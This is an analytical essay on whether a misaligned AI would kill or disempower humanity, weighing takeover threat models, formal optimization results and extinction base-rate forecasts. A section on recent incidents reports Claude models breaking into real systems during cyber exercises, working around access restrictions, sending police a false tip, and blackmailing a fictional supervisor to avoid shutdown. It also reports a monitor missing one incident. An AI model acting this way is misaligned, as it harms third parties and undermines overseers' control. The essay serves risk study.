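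Soares argues that an AI would not have to choose between mining asteroids and using the Earth, so the Earth would not be safe just because it holds a minute share of the solar system's resources. The AI would harvest living things, including people, for fuel as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It could also kill people by displacement, without touching them, if it took their sunlight by enclosing the Sun in solar collectors and left the Earth to freeze.

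Soares doesn't expect people's usefulness to protect them for long. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. People still keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same materials into something more useful. An AI that could rearrange matter well enough might replace people with better workers or trading partners.

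Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument beyond people in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They think most possible minds would not value other minds. A superintelligence like that would probably be "resource-hungry" and leave no room for any other civilisation in its region of the universe.

The conclusion follows only if the AI is completely indifferent and strong enough to take what it can use. Soares says he assumes the indifference in his post.

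### What the formal models show

The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a formal version of part of this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. They prove that if the AI keeps raising its score on this goal until it settles in a final state, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could take resources from it to raise the score further, so the state would not be final.

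Suppose a town has 100 hectares to divide between f hectares of factories and r hectares of reservoirs. The residents' welfare is √f + √r, so they do best with some of each. An AI planner maximises f alone, starting from 10 hectares of factories.

| Hectares of factories | Hectares of reservoirs | AI's score | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
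| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

At first the score and the residents' welfare rise together, so the planner looks well designed. After 50 hectares, welfare falls, but the planner keeps replacing reservoirs. If a law the planner could not evade protected 20 hectares of reservoirs, welfare would end at 13.4, higher than at the start.

Without such protection, the damage can be much worse than in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider cases where gains in some features cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. In these cases, if the features missing from the AI's objective can fall far enough, optimizing that objective will push people's welfare below any given level.

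The theorem covers features that the goal leaves out entirely. If the planner maximised √f + 0.01√r instead, it would keep 0.01 hectares of reservoirs, which is less than half a tennis court and would hardly help a town. But 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the same weight could be enough for people if the AI controlled a whole solar system. The result also depends on the square roots, which make the first hectare of anything the most valuable. A planner that maximised f + 0.01r would keep no reservoirs at all.

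*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates the hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. It calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after an observation in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It divides a typical argument for the hypothesis into four steps and works out what a model must contain to test each one.

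| Step in the argument | What the model must contain |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify perfectly what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are built from simpler parts, not labels that the designer supplies |
| An AI with a flawed goal gains by disrupting its surroundings | Surroundings that an agent can change or dismantle almost entirely |
| Extreme disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
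| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | At least one way to do so, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or finding effects its designers did not foresee |

The model must also be a serious attempt to describe reality. But experts can only prove anything with it if they can work out the best strategy for each goal, and each of the four requirements makes this harder by complicating the model. The real world, for example, meets all four requirements, but nobody can work out the best strategies in it.

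The town in the example fails most of these tests because its reservoirs are a basic quantity, no outcome counts as extinction, and the planner cannot evade the law. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is therefore good evidence that an optimizer will sacrifice what its goal omits, but weak evidence that people would die out. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that present scientific methods may be unable to settle the question, since experiments could require building dangerous systems. They add that nobody knows whether such extreme optimization is achievable, and that researchers may be able to study parts of the problem separately.

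### How much it would cost to spare people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. For example, the Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured the rest would lose only that share by leaving the Earth's supply alone.

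The AI would not gain much by burning living things either. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning everything would give the AI a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of the Earth's sunlight.

Sparing people would take so few resources that even a slight preference for or against them could determine what an AI does to them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on many things they barely care about. For example, they spend about a thousandth of the world's economic output on conservation.

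Conservation still fails many species, partly because the people who pay for it are seldom the ones clearing the land. A single AI in control of everything would not have this problem, so a slight preference for keeping humans alive might be enough to save them. Many competing AIs might behave more like people.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that AIs might be slightly kind for moral reasons or might spare people as part of a trade. Some of these trades are acausal, meaning that the parties cannot communicate but can predict what each other would do. Christiano gives a version in which people simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare people, since doing so would require it to give up almost nothing. Greenblatt nevertheless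 thinks it would be "totally insane" to depend on such arguments.

Soares finds this kind of reasoning unconvincing. He also thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Even an AI that cared slightly might care about something other than the people now alive. Humans who preserved a forest might still alter it to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and an AI that liked something roughly human might replace people with a version it preferred. But Soares does not claim to be certain that nobody would survive.

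Christiano is more convincing about how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity, at least if the AI can expand into space. Wanting more resources would then be a poor explanation for killing everyone, and the outcome would depend on preferences that nobody can yet predict. But the figure of a billionth is a share of what an AI might eventually control. Sparing humanity would take a much larger share of the resources of an AI still confined to the Earth.

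### How rapid growth could destroy the habitat anyway

Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible danger than an AI enclosing the Sun. In the early stages of its expansion, an AI might build factories and power stations so fast that they made the Earth uninhabitable.

People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year and came from sources such as nuclear fusion, it would pass 10,000 terawatts after nine years. Almost all of that energy would end up as heat, which would warm the planet by about 5°C, not counting effects such as melting ice that would add to the warming. People already take about a fifth of the land's potential plant growth, so an AI that instead covered farmland with solar panels would compete with them for food.

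Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. For an AI with no rivals and plans lasting ten billion years, a month is about eight trillionths of the time available. But the same delay could leave an AI far behind a rival. If two AIs start level and each doubles its industry every week, and one pauses for four weeks to protect the climate, the other becomes 16 times as large, and the paused AI's share of their combined industry falls from a half to about 6%.

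For this reason, Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. He considers it less likely that a wholly indifferent AI would kill people simply for their resources. If rival AIs ruined the climate while racing to build factories, the human deaths would still be a side effect. One AI holding back alone would achieve little, just as one settler holding back would have done little to protect the locust's valleys.

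Getting from a ruined climate to human extinction is harder. People live on every continent and eat many different foods, traits that would protect most species well. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail. Planet-wide heat would overcome some of these protections, but a war or a financial collapse might not.

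### Attacking people who could interfere

Soares adds that an indifferent AI might kill people because they could build another superintelligent system, which might become a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than defending against anything they might build. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to executing a criminal to save the resources that prison would take.

Trying to switch an AI off could also lead to conflict. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people who notice an AI doing something they did not intend will try to correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives the AI a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal if people stop it or change the goal.

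Killing people for these reasons would be a targeted attack, even if the AI felt no hatred. The AI's plan would fail if people could still build a rival or switch the AI off. The locusts never threatened the settlers in this way, so the comparison with extinct species may make an attack seem less likely than it is. The Belgian commissioner's threat against the people of Inongo is a closer parallel.

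An AI may have less reason to attack people as it becomes more powerful. Christiano thinks that weak systems might kill many people during a takeover, or threaten to, because they could not otherwise be sure of winning. A powerful system could guard against interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another person in the discussion suggested that even assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would take very few resources.

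The story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains both kinds of harm. Kraus (2025) describes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal website Lawfare. The fictional AI starts a pandemic as a targeted attack while it is still gaining power. Later it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and deaths from the power plants would be a side effect.

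### Failures without a consistent goal

All these accounts assume that a misaligned AI would consistently pursue some goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper listed on Anthropic's alignment blog, asks whether AI systems will instead fail by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

Researchers can look for signs of an unintended goal by giving a system the same task many times. If its mistakes repeatedly push towards the same result, it may be pursuing such a goal, whereas mistakes that lead to unrelated results are more likely to come from a malfunction.

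Harm from scattered mistakes is closest to an accident. It could still be severe if the system ran a power grid or a chemical plant. But random errors are unlikely to make a system wage a long campaign against people trying to stop it, or keep taking land for decades. If AI systems fail mainly in this way, records of industrial accidents are a better guide than wars or extinctions.

The two kinds of failure can also occur together. A system with no long-term goals might still pursue its current task persistently enough to harm anyone in its way.

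### Losing influence, or living alongside AI

People could also lose control of their future without any sudden disaster. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Governments and companies that depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers have reasons to treat them well. If AI takes over those roles, the same institutions could keep running while needing people less and less.

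Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation. In their account, people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose the ability to influence the results, and then lose any realistic way of taking the decisions back. They might remain alive and even prosperous. Handing over decisions does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the systems.

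This too would be a side effect if companies and governments adopted AI to save money or keep up with competitors. It might lead to other harms later. In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, people die only after the automated companies have stopped needing them.

A misaligned AI could also coexist with people, because powerful agents with different goals do not always fight. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among them, although the wolves could easily take their young. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI both to destroy people and to avoid them, so we cannot predict which it would do from its capability alone.

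These examples are less reassuring when the stronger side is expanding. People mostly ignore insects, but that doesn't protect the insects in a valley when someone ploughs it. Avoidance works best when the two sides need different things or each has somewhere else to go.

Kraus suggests that a superintelligent system might have to contend with billions of other capable AI agents as well as people. Those agents might stop any one system from taking over if enough of them supported people or the existing order. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post replied that colonial powers constantly fought one another and still conquered other peoples. Rival AIs could similarly reach agreements that left people out.

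### What AI systems have done so far

The clearest recent examples come from tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic examined four incidents in September 2026, all from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models broke into real systems that had nothing to do with the exercises.

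Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to escape oversight.

The break-ins were a means to an end, but any harm to the owners was a side effect. The models would have done just as well in the exercise if the break-ins had harmed nobody.

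Whether the harm was also an accident depends on what each model believed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the test and added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but clearer signs that they were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This looks more like recklessness than a simple mistake, though an indifferent system would have had no reason to stop even then.

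The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a separate test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Milder cases have occurred outside these exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on data access on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. The form was probably the closest to a pure accident. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false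 tip about an unsolved killing while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Working around a restriction is closer to indifference, because the model reached its objective by disregarding a limit someone had set.

Simulations have also produced behaviour much closer to a targeted attack. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. The model used the threat deliberately, since its plan could work only if the supervisor had something to fear. A 2026 follow-up reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original tests. It also describes simulated agents that acted against a user's instructions for their own reasons, such as protecting another model.

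The real incidents therefore look mostly like side-effect harm, but they are a small and unusual sample. The most serious ones happened when people had asked a model to attack something, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had already identified. None of the incidents involved an AI competing with people for land, food or energy, so they provide little evidence for or against Soares's scenario.

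### Where the comparison with species fails

Locusts could not influence what settlers wanted, whereas people design AI systems and can change them. Kraus makes a related point about the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. AI companies can supervise training, pause it to check its progress and test difficult cases, but no engineer did any of this for evolution. The companies also have to obey laws and sell useful products.

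Anthropic's tests provide some support for this view. In a reconstruction of the cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how serious the problem was. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

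Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such tests cannot show whether a much more powerful system is safe, because developers can only learn from failures that do not kill everyone. Kraus replies that this assumes a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems too powerful to stop. If abilities grow more gradually, developers can learn something about each generation of systems from the one before it.

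Because AI systems are trained on human writing, their relationship with people also differs from that of any other species. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as not killing people. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post makes the narrower claim that systems trained on human culture might learn to respect other beings' boundaries, and so leave people alone without caring about them in particular.

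Human writing contains bad examples too. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. An AI trained on such text may be less likely to be wholly indifferent to people, but that would not help them if it had learned to be hostile.

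People can also negotiate, unlike locusts or vultures. They have the most to offer while an AI still depends on them for computer chips, electricity and permission to operate. But this ability did little for the Congolese villagers, because the rubber companies could force them to work. An agreement that relies on people's ability to switch an AI off may not last once they lose it.

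## What the extinction record implies for estimates of AI harm

Two forecasters have used the history of catastrophes and extinctions to estimate the risk from AI. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated about a 5% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then added ten percentage points for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would wipe out humanity within 50 years as about 4% using one kind of average and 0.03% using another.

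### Steinhardt's list of catastrophes

Steinhardt searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters for events that had killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. He found 85, of which 33 were wars, 28 were famines and three were natural disasters. He then made a stricter list of 17 events that killed at least 1% in less than ten years. Eleven of these happened after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year.

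Deadlier events were rarer, roughly in proportion, so an event that kills 10% of humanity should be a tenth as common as one that kills 1%. That gives a probability of 0.002 a year, or a 5% chance in 25 years. Steinhardt did not extend this pattern to events that kill everyone, but doing so gives 0.0002 a year, or about a 1% chance in 50 years.

There is little evidence for the upper end of the line. An earlier draft, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives a death toll for each event. Only the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%) killed more than 10%, and both came before 1500. The worst event since then was the Second World War, at 3.1%. Steinhardt's line has a tail exponent of 1, but the standard formula gives higher exponents for his data, which make very large events less likely. All three rows below assume 0.02 events a year that kill at least 1%:

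| Basis | Tail exponent | Chance in 25 years of an event that kills at least 10% | Chance in 50 years of an event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's line | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| Formula, all 17 events | 1.36 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Formula, 11 events since 1500 | 2.66 | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

Eleven events are too few to estimate the exponent reliably. Adding one more event the size of the Black Death would lower it from 2.66 to 1.6. The 1% figure therefore depends mostly on which line the forecaster fits to the data.

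The list also depends on disputed death tolls. China's famine of 1959–1961 is not among the 17. It would qualify only if it killed about 30 million people, or 1% of the roughly three billion then alive, and estimates run from 16.5 to 45 million. The ten-year limit also excludes slower harm. At the 2023 rate, air pollution would take just over ten years to contribute to the deaths of 1% of the world's population.

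### What Steinhardt took from extinct species

Steinhardt also studied extinctions to see what usually causes them. He writes that about 34% of all mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but the figures in his draft cover only mammals over 10 kg. About 10% of species between 10 and 50 kg disappeared, compared with 79% of those over a tonne.

Steinhardt concluded that most species die out because of a natural disaster, a change in their habitat, or the arrival of another species that they have not adapted to and that can survive without them. The rats on Big South Cape were such an arriving species. AI can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in much larger groups than people can, so he thought it shared important traits with invasive species and human armies. He also saw reasons for optimism, since no earlier technology had itself caused a catastrophe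 of this size and AI might help prevent famines.

In the published post, he did not convert extinction rates into a probability for AI. The ten percentage points he added were his own judgement, and he left the reasons for a later post.

### Freitas-Groff's choice of species

Freitas-Groff used extinction rates as probabilities, asking what share of other species die out when a much more capable one appears. His best-known example is the megafauna, the largest land animals. Half of these species died out after people arrived.

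But people are the only species Freitas-Groff knows of that has caused widespread extinctions, and other primates are intelligent too. He therefore also divided the 50% by the number of great ape species (eight), which gives 6.25%, and by the number of primate species (about 450), which gives 0.11%. He did the same with other figures, and added estimates of how many birds die out when people introduce a mammal to an island.

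Dividing by 450 is hard to defend, because a monkey species that has never wiped out another species is weak evidence about a system more capable than people. But without the division, humans are the only member of the reference class. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the one species that caused many extinctions is probably also the most intelligent, so superhuman AI could be more dangerous to people than people have been to other species.

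He also had to decide how fast an AI would act, since the megafauna took thousands of years to disappear. He gave some weight to the assumption that AI would take as long as people did, so almost nothing would happen in 50 years. He gave the remaining weight to the assumption that speed depends on computing power, so 50 years would be long enough for all the damage.

A sudden arrival may be more dangerous than a gradual one. In Freitas-Groff's figures, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He compares this to the worry that AI could become very powerful before people have time to adapt.

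### How the average changes the answer

The ordinary average of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%. Freitas-Groff also used the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The odds here are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and the cube root of their product is 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 4.0%.

Very low estimates affect the geometric average much more than the ordinary one. If the lowest estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.11%, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric average would fall to 0.9%. A single zero would make the geometric average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value.

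He combined the species with several other reference classes:

| Reference class | Ordinary average, 50 years | Geometric average, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost to a newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Extrapolation from deaths caused by current AI | 0.07% | 0.14% |
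| Asteroids, biological attacks and other known threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Later in the document he gives 8.2% and 0.9% for the species class, so the exact figures are not very reliable. He calls the whole exercise rough and non-academic.

The estimate for inventions also depends heavily on its starting assumption. No invention has yet caused human extinction, and after n threatening inventions, his formula gives a 1/(2n + 2) chance that the next one will. That chance is 6.3% if the forecaster counts seven earlier inventions and 0.6% if they count 81.

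The ordinary average is better justified for the combined figure. If the classes are rival accounts of the risk and one of them is right, the overall chance is the ordinary average of their probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its account is right. This favours 3.75% over 0.03%, but it also means that the answer depends heavily on how much weight the most alarming classes get.

### The limit on natural extinction

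Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a much lower risk from natural hazards by using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Over 50 years, these yearly limits add up to 0.36% and 0.06%.

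One objection is that people can do this calculation only because their ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of the resulting bias. The limits stayed within a factor of two unless humans could become capable of science only after a long and nearly fixed time, a condition they considered implausible.

Extending Steinhardt's line to events that kill everyone gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, almost three times the higher limit. So for epidemics and other dangers that early humans also faced, the true rate must fall below the line before the share of people killed reaches 100%.

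The limit does not apply to dangers that people create. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times the higher limit. They add that our ancestors probably drove some other human species extinct. Those species may have survived for a very long time beforehand, but that would not have protected them from a new and more capable rival.

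### A model of all-or-nothing harm

Freitas-Groff's method treats the share of species that die out as the chance that humanity will. A hypothetical model shows why harm within one species can look very different from losses across many. An agent takes a share f of a resource such as farmland, and a species survives if the remaining 1 − f is at least as much as it needs. Suppose there are 100 species, and the first needs 1% of the resource, the second 2%, and so on up to 100%.

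| Share taken by the agent | Number of species lost | Deaths in the species that needs 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | None |
| 50% | 50 | None |
| 60% | 60 | None |
| 61% | 61 | All |
| 90% | 90 | All |

The number of lost species rises smoothly as the agent takes more, but the species that needs 40% is unharmed until the agent has taken 60%, and then it dies out. If a forecaster thinks every value of f, the share the agent takes, is equally likely, they would give that species a 60% chance of no harm, a 40% chance of extinction, and no chance of partial harm. But on Steinhardt's line, 90 out of 100 events that kill at least 1% of people kill less than 10%, and only one kills everyone.

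If harm from AI worked like the model, a long record of mild AI disasters would be a poor guide to the chance of a total one. A record with no mild disasters would not be very reassuring either, because the species that needs 40% loses no members even when the agent has taken 59%.

The model greatly overestimates extinctions among real species. People take about a fifth of the land's potential plant growth, which in the model would wipe out 20% of species, but only 0.6% of those assessed for the Red List have died out since 1500. Extinction debt may explain part of the gap. Most species must also need much less plant growth than the model assumes, or live where people take little of it.

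### What would fill the middle

Partial losses become more likely when an agent takes different amounts in different places. Suppose the species that needs 40% is spread evenly over ten separate regions, and the agent takes 5% of the resource in the first region, 15% in the second, and so on up to 95% in the tenth. The agent takes more than 60% in four of the regions, so 40% of the species dies, even though the average taken is 50%, which would cause no deaths in the simple model.

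Protecting some regions also leaves survivors. If a law protects two of the ten regions and the agent cannot evade it, a fifth of the species survives even if the agent takes everything else.

Slow onset helps only if someone can stop the agent. If the agent's share grows by five percentage points a year in every region, the species loses another region every two years, which gives people time to respond. At 50 points a year, the species would lose five of its remaining six regions within the first year.

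People also differ in how easily they can get what they need. In Bengal in 1943, farm labourers starved while others could still buy rice, and even China's famine of 1959–61 killed no more than about 7% of the population. Harm to food supplies therefore usually kills some people but not everyone. All-or-nothing harm is more plausible for things that everyone shares, such as the air or a habitable climate.

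A species can lose nearly all its members without going extinct. The white-backed vulture fell to 0.1% of its earlier numbers in India and still survives. Humanity might likewise survive a catastrophe that killed billions, though Sienicki and Sienicki note that a population able to reproduce would have better prospects than isolated survivors.

### The objection that no reference class exists

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they reject animal extinction as a reference class for these estimates. In their view, the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and animal extinctions provide no evidence about either.

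Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physics helps them work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the probabilities given for AI catastrophe as guesses.

Guesses about the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put it at 3% by 2100, while the median for people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. Months of debate changed few minds. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

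Forecasters' past success does not show whose guesses about very rare events to trust, because ordinary forecasts barely test that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule.

Freitas-Groff argued that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. He was responding to the complaint that forecasters play "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. In his data, only the megafauna gave a chance of extinction around or above 50%, so anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must rely heavily on that case or on arguments from outside the record.

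A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They accept that past catastrophes can provide qualitative insights, but object to using numerical risk estimates to justify costly policies.

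The extinction record cannot show whether people will lose control of AI. At most, it is evidence about what might happen afterwards. If the chance of losing control is 20% and the chance of extinction after that is 5%, the overall chance is 1%. If the first figure could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.05% to 2.5%, even if we knew from the extinction record that the second figure was exactly 5%.
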